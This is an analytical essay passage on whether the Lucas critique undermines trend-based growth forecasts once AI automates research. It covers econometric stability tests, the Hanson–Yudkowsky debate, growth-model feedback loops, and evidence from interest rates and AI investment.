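A forecaster who extended the old Phillips curve into the mid-1970s would have been wrong under either explanation. If Klein was right, the forecast would have failed because the models lacked a mechanism in a sector that had looked too small to matter, and model builders added it only after the prices had jumped.

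The model builders also objected to rational expectations as the remedy. Franco Modigliani agreed that economists should take people's reactions to policy into account, but saw no reason to believe that everyone understood the effects of monetary policy. Klein complained that economists were using a model to generate expectations and then estimating the same model with them, without checking whether anyone held such expectations. He proposed surveying people regularly instead and putting the results into the models. Some economists had tried this before Lucas's paper came out. In 1974 a version of the Wharton model included an index of consumer sentiment and a survey of firms' investment plans.

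### How rare true regime changes are

Christopher Sims raised a different objection in 1982, which Rudebusch (2002) summarises in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*. Sims considered it unrealistic to study discrete, permanent changes in a policy rule. People know that governments change course, so they assign probabilities to a range of possible rules. An apparent new regime is then often just another draw from a distribution that people already have in mind.

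Lucas's tax credit fits this description. Once firms have seen the credit come and go for decades, reintroducing it is a normal event within a known regime. As with Marschak's tax, an economist could estimate its effect from the earlier times it was in force.

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, turned this reasoning into a method. They call an intervention modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about the policy regime and so does not have large effects through expectations. To judge this, they compare its direct effects with their historical variation. In a model of postwar US monetary policy, they found that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. Forecasters can reliably predict the effects of these interventions with a linear model fitted to past data, and the effects can still be large enough to matter.

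Their method is a reasonable guide to whether a fitted relationship is safe to use. If automated research moved growth far outside its historical range and people revised their expectations accordingly, it would not be modest by this standard, nor would it be another draw from a distribution that people already have in mind.

### Tests on macroeconomic data

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found almost no empirical support for the critique and many studies with evidence against it.

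They illustrated the evidence against the Lucas critique with a test of "super exogeneity" on British data on the demand for money. An economist using this test first looks for a change in the equation that describes policy, then checks whether the equation for private behaviour also changed. If only the policy equation changed, people do not seem to have adapted.

The test is informative only if it would detect a change in behaviour. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé 2001) applied it to artificial data from a model in which the critique holds by construction, and found that it cannot detect such changes in small samples. Macroeconomic samples are usually small, since 40 years of quarterly data gives only 160 observations.

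Rudebusch also used artificial data, but with a model and policy changes that he considered more realistic than Lindé's. In his simulated economies, households and firms look ahead and know the central bank's rule. The central bank follows one rule for 120 quarters and then another for the next 120.

Rudebusch based the rules on published estimates for the Federal Reserve before and after about 1980. By one such estimate, in the 1960s and 1970s it set its interest rate 0.81 points higher for each extra point of inflation, and from 1987 it set it 1.53 points higher. (Rudebusch raised both numbers, because the lower one would have made the simulated economy unstable.)

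Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model, the kind Lucas warned against, to the artificial data. In this model, output and inflation depend only on past values. He used the Chow test, a standard way to check whether coefficients differ between two periods, and repeated the exercise 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules.

When nothing has changed, this test should indicate a break in about 5 percent of samples. In the simulations where people looked ahead and the rule changed, it indicated a break in only 6 percent of samples in the median case and 16 percent in the highest. When Rudebusch made the simulated economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest figure rose to 45 percent.

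Rudebusch concluded that the policy changes had made little difference to the coefficients, and that the test was not simply too weak to detect a difference. He compared average coefficients under six rules and found that the differences were economically modest. The responses to temporary shocks were also similar.

The differences look more important for long-run questions. In one of Rudebusch's models, the coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 under one policy rule and 0.72 under another. If output did not react, a permanent one-point shock to the inflation equation would eventually raise inflation by 10 points under the first rule and about 3.6 under the second. This fits Lucas's view that a model can forecast well over short periods and still be wrong about lasting changes. Rudebusch warned against using such a model for policy rules outside historical experience.

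Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a flaw in the standard tests, which assume that the random errors in the equations are equally large before and after a break. But a new policy rule can also change how volatile the economy is. In their simulations, the typical error in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65 when the central bank began to respond firmly to inflation. With samples of 82 and 61 quarters, the uncorrected test detected the break in the inflation equation only 9 percent of the time. Correcting for the change in volatility raised the detection rate to 45 percent for the inflation equation, but only from 3 to 17 percent for the output equation.

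Given these rates, the earlier failures to find a break are weak evidence that there was none. If a test detects a real break 9 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a negative result is almost as likely with a break (91 percent) as without one (95 percent). A positive result from the corrected test is much stronger evidence, because it is nine times as likely with a break in the inflation equation as without one.

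Lubik and Surico got such results on actual US data from 1960 to 2005. The uncorrected test detected no break in the equations for output and inflation, while the corrected one detected breaks in both, and in the one for interest rates. They dated the breaks to 1980 for interest rates, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. This timing fits the change in monetary policy under Paul Volcker, who became Federal Reserve chairman in 1979, but any other lasting change in those years could have caused the same breaks.

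Lubik and Surico's detection rates also depend on a drastic change in policy. In their main simulation, the central bank at first responds so weakly to inflation that more than one path of the economy is consistent with rational expectations. When they simulated a change between two firmer rules, the corrected test detected the break in the inflation equation only 23 percent of the time.

Behaviour may well have shifted with policy around 1980. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether models designed to withstand such shifts actually do. They compared two kinds of small model on US data from 1966 to 1997. The forward-looking models had equations derived from the choices of households and firms with rational expectations. The backward-looking model used only past values and was not derived from such choices.

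Estrella and Fuhrer split the data at the third quarter of 1979 and tested whether the equations for output and inflation were the same in both periods. For the backward-looking model, the p-value was 0.35, meaning that differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance 35 percent of the time if the equations had not changed. For the simplest forward-looking model, the p-value was about 9 in a quadrillion. It rose to 0.0015 when they allowed that model's errors to persist from one quarter to the next, which brought the model closer to the data.

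The simplest forward-looking model was easy to reject. It fitted the data very badly even before 1979, and the rejection was entirely due to a shift in the average levels of inflation and output, which the model failed to explain. The version with persistent errors is a fairer test, but its result is less certain than the initial p-value of 0.0015 suggests. The p-value rose to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer allowed for the small sample.

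The backward-looking model was not fully stable either. A test that searched for the most likely break date, instead of fixing it in advance, found a break in 1983 (p = 0.019), the same year in which Lubik and Surico found a break in output. The forward-looking models failed the same test far more clearly.

Rudebusch cites two further studies that found instability in models with deep parameters, one a model of business investment and the other a model of the whole economy. Estrella and Fuhrer explain that this can happen when a model is wrong about what people want and what constrains them, or about how they form expectations.

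Many modern models assume that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in any given quarter. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that economists have often criticised this assumption because the chance may depend on policy, so the parameter may be less deep than it looks. Firms would presumably change their prices more often if inflation rose to 50 percent a year.

Estrella and Fuhrer recommended testing every model for stability before using it to analyse policy, whatever theory it came from. They did not conclude that economists should give up on forward-looking models. They also cautioned that a model that has stayed stable through past changes may still fail in a future one.

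## Why automated research could break a fitted growth trend

AI could make a fitted growth relationship fail in three ways. Research input could come to depend on output, since a richer economy could buy more machine researchers. People could change their decision rules, for example by saving less because they expect to be richer later. And the technology of research could change, so that λ and β have different values when machines do the work.

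Any of these can happen without the others. If research input starts to depend on output, growth departs from its trend even if households and firms follow the same rules and research works as before. An early version of this argument was about computer chips rather than GDP.

### Moore's law with faster engineers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size doubles at regular intervals, often put at 18 months. Forecasters have often applied the same rate to computing speed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph that extended this trend. A single line on the graph marked the dates when a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a human brain, a thousand times as powerful and a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether the old trend could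 continue once such machines existed.

Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. (He was answering on the spot, and Yudkowsky does not treat this as his settled view.)

Yudkowsky's objection was that chips improve because engineers work on them, not because time passes. If the engineers worked faster, chips should improve faster. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, and are then replaced by software minds that run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The minds then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total approaches 36 months, by which time computing speed would be infinite. If the minds moved to faster chips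 continuously, instead of once per doubling, the total would be 26 months.

Yudkowsky had already published this calculation in a December 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, and points to a similar model from 1999 by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 2013 he connected the calculation to the Lucas critique. The connection is loose, since nobody in the example changes a decision rule in response to a new policy. Haavelmo's idea of autonomy fits better because the trend depends on both how hard chips are to improve and how fast the engineers work, so it fails when their speed changes.

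He did not believe the 36-month figure, since no physical computer can be infinitely fast. His prediction was qualitative, as it had been in another 2008 post, *The Weak Inside View*. He expected progress to be faster than the old trend but could not calculate by how much.

The disagreement with Kurzweil depends on the exponent β in the idea production function. Let A be computing speed, and hold the number of engineers fixed. An engineer who thinks twice as fast does two years' work in one, so research per calendar year rises in proportion to A. Previous progress makes further progress harder by a factor of A^β, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1−β).

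With β at zero, the doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, as in Yudkowsky's calculation. With β at one half, they take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, and the total time approaches about 61 months as the doublings continue. With β at 1, every doubling takes 18 months and Kurzweil's line stays straight. With β above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the engineers work faster.

There is some historical evidence about β. Yudkowsky notes that the chipmaker Intel increased its researcher-hours and spending exponentially, but computing power doubled in less time than the spending did. With human engineers, the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input equals λ/β, so λ/β must have been above 1. Unless λ is above 1, β must be below 1, and faster engineers would speed up progress. But β must also be above zero, because constant progress took a growing amount of research,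 so the 36-month figure is too short even if its other assumptions hold.

This estimate is rough because equipment makers and university scientists also improved chips. If their efforts grew faster than Intel's, β is higher than Intel's figures imply.

The calculation also assumes that everything in the laboratory speeds up along with the engineers, including, as Yudkowsky says, their sensors and machinery. Suppose instead that a fifth of the work in each doubling consists of physical experiments that always take the same time. No doubling can then take less than 3.6 months, however fast the engineers think. Computing speed never becomes infinite, but if β is zero, it eventually doubles five times as often as before.

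Engineers already used computers while Moore's law held, but their progress did not accelerate. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, but none of the knowledge behind them. He guessed that the next doubling would take about 17 months instead of 18, because computing power wasn't what limited their work. If the engineers themselves were running on those computers, their progress would speed up many times over. The same thought experiment can be applied to a whole economy by asking how much its research input would rise if it received extra output.

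### Hanson's case for the outside view

Yudkowsky's main opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their 2008 blog exchanges appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson recommended what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. For example, people can better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by recalling when they finished last year than by planning each trip, because thinking through the details tends to make their estimates more optimistic and less accurate.

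Hanson's outside view led him to expect a break in the 2 percent trend. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, he described history as long periods of steady growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps, which came with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their statistics he concluded that another was perhaps overdue, and that the economy might then double every week to every month. (An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.) Yudkowsky also expected the trend to break, but he and Hanson disagreed about which evidence could be used to predict how.

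Hanson argued that forecasters should test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, because theories are easy to invent and forecasters can't rule out the bad ones where little is known. Moore's law describes a measured trend, but nobody had measured the "difficulty" of improving chips or the "optimization" that engineers apply to improving them.

He also compared forecasts of explosive growth to the sales projections of dot-com companies. A company can consider many models of demand and find that its sales explode in half of them, but very few companies grow like that. A model that predicts an explosion is therefore weak evidence that one will happen. Feedback loops are common in ordinary growth theory too. Better transport, for instance, enlarges markets, which allows more specialised industries, including those that improve transport. Researchers also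 tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so returns to research diminish.

Yudkowsky asked whether an observer following Hanson's rule before humans existed could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested on other animals. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The rule can exclude a bad theory, but it can't guarantee that a tested one covers the new case. Yudkowsky also cited the financial models of the time, some of which were standard in the industry but did not allow for falling house prices.

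Yudkowsky also complained that people who take the outside view choose different sets of past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Each set gives a different forecast, and the method provides no way to choose among them. Hanson's set has only four jumps, two of them biological, and cannot support a figure as precise as a week to a month.

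But Yudkowsky's own theory had a similar problem, which he partly acknowledged. He listed three readings of Moore's law that all fit the same data. Computing power might grow exponentially with time or with the amount of thinking engineers have done, or its growth might reflect diminishing returns to exponentially rising investment. He used his knowledge of causes to choose between them, and in 2013 he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

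Hanson had built a structural model himself. His 1998 paper on machine intelligence studied an economy that could turn computers into skilled workers by running copies of human brains. It used one of the simplest models of growth, in which workers become more productive with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the model only increased the number of workers, although AI might also make them faster or better designed. He argued that ten people working for ten years achieve more than a hundred people working for one, and that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher.

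Hanson defended treating labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky's 2013 report, he added that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he thought it negligible, since modellers usually have to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omissions in this case all made the forecast too low.

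In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2010 post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson had already written that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are matters most. By this standard, a growth trend has no automatic advantage over the idea production function, which comes from the field Hanson recommended as a source of tested concepts. Economists have tested both the trend and the function only on research done by humans.

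### The same argument for economic growth

The growth version of the argument needs no thinking speeds or superintelligence, only a change in what a research budget can buy. Start with a standard production function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, A technology, K capital and L the number of workers, which grows at the same rate n as the population. The exponent α is capital's share of income, here one third. Households invest a fixed fraction of output, so in the long run capital grows as fast as output does. The growth rates then satisfy

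growth of Y = growth of A + α × (growth of Y) + (1 − α) × n

Solving this for output gives

growth of Y = (growth of A) / (1 − α) + n

Output per person therefore grows at technology's growth rate divided by 1 − α, or 1.5 times as fast as technology when α is one third. Aghion and colleagues derive the same multiplier from a model of automation by Joseph Zeira. The multiplier arises because better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital raises output again.

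Suppose that λ/β is one third, population grows at 1 percent a year and the economy always spends the same share of its output on research. If the researchers are human, this budget pays their salaries, which rise with output per person. An economy that becomes twice as rich without gaining population therefore pays each researcher twice as much and employs no more of them. Research input grows at the same rate as the population, 1 percent a year. Technology grows at a third of that rate, 0.33 percent, and output per person grows at 0.5 percent.

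Next, suppose that machines do all the research and that a unit of machine research always costs the same amount of output. The same budget rule now makes research input grow as fast as output, so technology grows at one third of the growth rate of output:

growth of Y = 1.5 × (1/3) × (growth of Y) + 1% = 0.5 × (growth of Y) + 1%

The solution is 2 percent. Output per person grows at 1.0 percent a year, twice as fast as before.

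The feedback loop starts from the old output growth rate of 1.5 percent. If research input grows at that rate instead of 1 percent, output growth rises to 1.75 percent. Research input then grows at 1.75 percent, which raises output growth to 1.875 percent, and so on. Each round adds half as much as the one before, so growth settles at 2 percent instead of exploding.

A forecaster who fitted a trend to the old economy would have estimated growth of 0.5 percent. A more careful forecaster might have compared periods with different rates of population growth and noticed that growth per person was always half of population growth. This relationship would also fail, because the coefficient on population growth doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. Yet α, λ and β have not changed, nor have the shares of output that people invest and spend on research. A forecaster who knew these values and that machines had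 replaced human researchers could have calculated the new growth rate in advance.

The size of the change depends strongly on λ/β. If the ratio is one half, growth per person would rise from 0.75 to 3 percent, and if it is 0.6, from 0.9 to 9 percent. At two thirds or above, each round of the loop adds at least as much as the one before, so growth keeps accelerating.

### How fast growth would leave the trend

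The loop takes a long time to reach these long-run rates. The table shows growth of output per person, in percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3. The figures are calculated as if capital always kept pace with output, which makes the early changes somewhat too fast.

| Research done by | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
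| Machines at a constant price | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Machines at a constant price, with research input ten times higher from the start | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Machines, with 10 percent more research per unit of output each year | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

If machines merely replace human researchers at a constant price, growth takes 110 years to get halfway to its new rate. A forecaster who extended the old trend would make only small errors in the first two decades. The trend eventually breaks because research depends on output, but with these parameters that dependence alone can't produce rapid growth in the 2030s.

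Forecasts of rapid growth therefore need a further assumption. One possibility is that research input increases sharply when machines take over, because companies can run far more machines than there are scientists. With λ at 1, a tenfold increase raises growth tenfold at once, but the effect then fades. Another is that machine research keeps getting cheaper. If a given budget buys 10 percent more of it every year, growth starts slowly, passes 3 percent within 20 years and eventually reaches 11 percent. The last two columns of that row assume that the price decline continues forever, which nobody should expect.

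### Cheaper machine researchers and bottlenecks

Machine researchers could make themselves cheaper by designing better chips, or software that gets more research out of the same chips. This creates further feedback loops, which can be much faster than the one through the whole economy because better software doesn't require new factories. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model several such loops together, with and without bottlenecks.

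Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the software loop could sustain itself with a constant amount of hardware. Suppose doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In the idea production function, the extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of 2^λ, while the higher level of software slows it by a factor of 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ/β for software research is above 1.

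The corresponding threshold for the whole economy is lower, at two thirds, because better technology also leads to more capital. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output, and with it research input, by 1.5 percent, whereas a 1 percent improvement in software gives only 1 percent more research from the same chips. But λ and β may differ between software and technology in general, so the software loop could pass its threshold even if the economy-wide loop does not pass its own.

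Conditions like these explain why models of automated research so easily produce explosive growth. Sandberg (2009) reviewed models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed growth models in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This supports the claim that the trend could break. It also illustrates Hanson's complaint about sales projections, since how often models produce explosive growth does not measure how likely it is.

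Bottlenecks weaken all these loops. Forethought notes that sceptics expect the physical work of developing and producing hardware to limit AI progress. In the growth example, suppose people still do half of the research, so that a 1 percent increase in either human or machine research raises total research input by half a percent. Long-run growth per person then rises from 0.5 to only 0.67 percent. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and people. If the elasticity is below one and some essential tasks are left to people, long-run growth stays at 0.5 percent.

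The history of automation is a reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Zeira's model predicts that automating more production tasks raises both capital's share of income and the growth rate. Factories have automated tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but Aghion and colleagues point out that US growth and capital's share were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. A forecaster using this simple structural model would have wrongly predicted that growth would accelerate.

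Aghion and colleagues discuss two ways to repair the model. Firms and inventors may create new tasks for people as quickly as machines take over old ones. Or production may have weak links, so that automated goods become cheap and most spending goes to the goods that still require labour. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows steadily and capital's share of income levels off at about one third, even as nearly all tasks become automated.

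A steady trend can therefore coexist with continual automation, and may even result from it. This is the best historical argument for extending the trend into an economy with AI. But the argument is based on automating the production of goods. People still invented the machines, so research input depended on the number of people. Whether weak links would also hold back research depends on how many research tasks still need people or slow physical experiments.

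### Keeping λ and β fixed

The growth example assumes that machines do all the research, their price stays constant and the economy spends a fixed share of output on them. A forecaster can relax these assumptions and still find that long-run growth rises. For instance, a one-time, permanent change in the share spent on research does not affect the long-run growth rate.

The most important assumption is that λ and β keep the values they had with human researchers. If λ/β fell by a third when machines took over, from one third to two ninths, long-run growth per person would be 0.5 percent, the same as before, cancelling the benefit of buying research with output. If λ/β fell by half instead, growth would drop to 0.33 percent, below the old trend, and if it doubled, growth would accelerate without limit.

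Fairly ordinary changes could lower the ratio by a third. With β at 3, duplicated work among AI copies would do this if it lowered λ from 1 to 0.67. A higher β could have the same effect, for example if machines quickly used up the discoveries they were best suited to making.

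## How expected growth changes saving and investment

The growth examples so far assume that households invest a fixed share of output regardless of what they expect, and Lucas's critique applies to this assumption. Households that expect AI to make them much richer have a reason to spend more now, and firms that expect high returns have a reason to build more. A saving rate estimated when growth was 2 percent may therefore change once people expect 10 percent, just as the effect of a tax credit depended on how long firms thought it would last.

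### The consumption rule

Economists often describe saving with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the growth of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the return people would want for waiting a year if their consumption stayed the same. θ measures how strongly they dislike uneven consumption. (These symbols are unrelated to the ρ and θ in Lucas's equations.)

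The rule holds because people value an extra dollar less when they consume more. With θ at 2, people whose consumption rises by 3 percent value an extra dollar about 6 percent less. If their impatience is 1 percent, they will save only at an interest rate of at least 7 percent. At a lower rate they would rather spend now, or borrow. Every borrower needs a lender, so if everyone expects faster growth, the interest rate has to rise until people want to borrow no more than others will lend.

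Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set θ to 1 and ρ to 1 percent as a simple illustration. Under these values, growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Economists usually choose values of θ between 0.5 and 5, so the same growth could imply very different interest rates.

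In this illustration growth is given and the interest rate adjusts. If technology fixes the return on capital instead, people adjust their saving until growth satisfies the rule.

### Saving in a fully automated economy

Suppose machines do all the work, and each year the economy produces output worth 0.33 times its capital. Production isn't limited by a shortage of workers, so doubling the machines doubles output. If 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, capital earns a net return of 28 percent a year.

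If people save 25 percent of output, they add new machines equal to 8.25 percent of the existing stock each year. Some existing machines wear out, so the economy grows by 3.25 percent a year.

If savers instead follow the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 2, the rule becomes 28 = 1 + 2g, so growth is 13.5 percent. That requires adding machines equal to 18.5 percent of the stock each year, which takes 56 percent of output.

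| Saving behaviour | Share of output saved | Growth per year | Output after 20 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 25% | 3.25% | 1.9 |
| Ramsey rule, θ = 4 | 36% | 6.75% | 3.7 |
| Ramsey rule, θ = 2 | 56% | 13.5% | 12.6 |
| Ramsey rule, θ = 1 | 97% | 27% | 119 |

The savers with θ at 2 at first consume 41 percent less than people who save a quarter of output, but consume more than them after about six years. Saving 25 percent would be best only if θ were about 8.3, well above the usual range. A forecaster who keeps the old saving rate therefore assumes that people hardly respond to a 28 percent return.

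However, the Ramsey rule replaces one uncertain number with another, θ. Doubling θ halves growth, and economists estimated θ in economies where returns were much lower. The 97 percent saving rate that the rule implies is also hard to believe.

Assuming a fixed saving rate is a reasonable simplification for forecasting long-run growth in today's economy, where human labour is still scarce, but a poor one for an economy in which machines can replace all workers. In the standard production function with a capital share of one third, raising the saving rate from 25 to 56 percent would eventually raise output by about 50 percent but leave long-run growth unchanged. In the fully automated economy, the same increase would raise growth permanently.

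Whether people save more or less also depends on timing. People who expect automation have a reason to save less before it arrives, because they will be richer later, and a reason to save more once capital earns 28 percent.

### What interest rates imply about expected growth

If investors expected explosive growth within the next few decades, long-term real interest rates should already be very high. Chow and colleagues argue the same holds if investors expect AI to cause human extinction, since people who expect to die have little reason to save. In the online essay that became their paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

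Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries also showed higher real rates where expected growth was higher. This evidence supports the rule for ordinary growth rates, but applying it to 30 percent growth extrapolates far beyond the data.

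In a March 2026 podcast, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He took this as evidence against 30 percent growth any time soon, but thought that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect. With θ at 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 5 percent would add three percentage points to the interest rate. He roughly estimated that long-term rates had risen by 3 to 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy.

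#### Why rates might stay low

Uncertainty can hide even large changes in expected growth. People save as a precaution because a fall in consumption hurts them more than an equal rise helps. If growth follows a bell curve, the rule becomes

r = ρ + θ · g − ½ · θ² · (variance of g)

With θ at 2 and ρ at 1 percent, certain growth of 5 percent gives an interest rate of 11 percent. If expected growth is still 5 percent but its standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the rate is 3 percent, below the 5 percent that certain growth of 2 percent would give.

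The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on what the growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection: if new products keep extra spending as valuable as before, people have no reason to save less, and faster growth need not raise interest rates. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's.

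Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. They compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. In a later model by Maresca, presented in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The newsletter Blockworks explains that workers in this model cannot invest in risky assets and save desperately to protect their purchasing power. Maresca regards the two results as the ends of the theoretically possible range.

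#### How bond markets respond to AI news

Bond yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi counted news about AI progress as good if the arrival date of general AI forecast on the site Metaculus moved earlier, and bad if it moved later. The declines were concentrated around the good news.

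In a simple model with θ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Both readings are odd if the news was that AI was progressing faster. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI enriches wealthy households who save much of their income, and that it improves government finances and so makes Treasury bonds safer. Howard Kung and James Paron, who proposed the government finance explanation, question the pessimistic reading in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

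Many estimates of the natural rate of interest in the United States, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have faded, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in the natural rate in three-day windows around AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. AI news on those days therefore cannot explain the rise, though investors may have learned about AI on other days.

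Central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will invest more and households may save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower interest rates.

The bond market gives fairly good evidence that investors do not confidently expect 30 percent growth soon, but little evidence about whether they expect 5 percent or see a small chance of much faster growth.

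### What AI investment implies

Firms' spending suggests that growth expectations have risen. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) found that combined capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. As a share of US GDP, spending would rise from 0.6 percent in 2022 to 2.4 percent in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

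Wachter and Wachter estimated that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for this spending to break even. Allowing for further jumps, they calculated that AI could add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. They put expected long-run growth at about 7 percent a year.

Yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. With θ at 1, raising growth from 2 to 7 percent should add five points, but uncertainty offsets most of the increase. High investment can therefore occur alongside unremarkable interest rates. The growth estimates still depend on firms being right, on average, about the returns, because overinvestment would produce the same spending data.

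### Forward-looking investment in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes the response to expected growth in its forecast. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute determines how many labour tasks AI can perform. More automation raises output, which pays for more AI investment. As machines take over labour, the economy gradually becomes more like the fully automated example above.

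A single imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner maximises the value of households' consumption over all future years and, in the default version, knows exactly how much compute each stage of automation will require. Expanding capital quickly costs extra, so the planner cannot build everything at once.

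GATE's default results are extreme. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. The forecast for 2027 is 23 percent growth, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The optimal AI investment in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and about 65 times what the five technology companies actually spent on capital that year. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner gains a great deal by automating their work sooner.

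Potlogea and Ho weakened the planner's incentives. When the planner saw only part of the benefits of research, investment in 2025 barely changed. When the planner also faced a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks, investment fell to about 15 percent of world output. They then assumed that workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still exceeded 30 percent around full automation.

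Explosive growth at full automation thus depends less on the planner's foresight than near-term investment does. But even the uncertain planner gives full automation a 50 percent chance, and *GATE* assumes that it is in fact possible. These simulations do not show what would happen if investors thought full automation very unlikely or ignored the possibility.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several causes for the serious gap between optimal and actual investment, including fear of future taxes and regulation, and the possibility that investors can see an error in the model. They also take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. GATE doesn't calculate interest rates that we could compare with real ones to help decide between these explanations.

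Assuming a fixed investment rate would have made the forecast too low instead. A forecaster who in 2022 held the five companies' spending at 0.6 percent of US GDP would have predicted about $190 billion for 2026, a quarter of what the companies now plan. Investors have responded strongly to AI, but far less than a planner with perfect foresight would.

### When people do not foresee the change

Rational expectations are hardest to defend for a regime that nobody has experienced. People can learn the true probabilities of events that recur, such as recessions, but no household has lived through automated research. Informed people also disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth.

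Lucas limited his argument about consumption to changes that people understand in advance. He conceded that if people do not understand a change, it may be unclear how to apply his theory, and forecasting may be impossible. But he saw no reason to expect an equation fitted to past data to be accurate in that case either.

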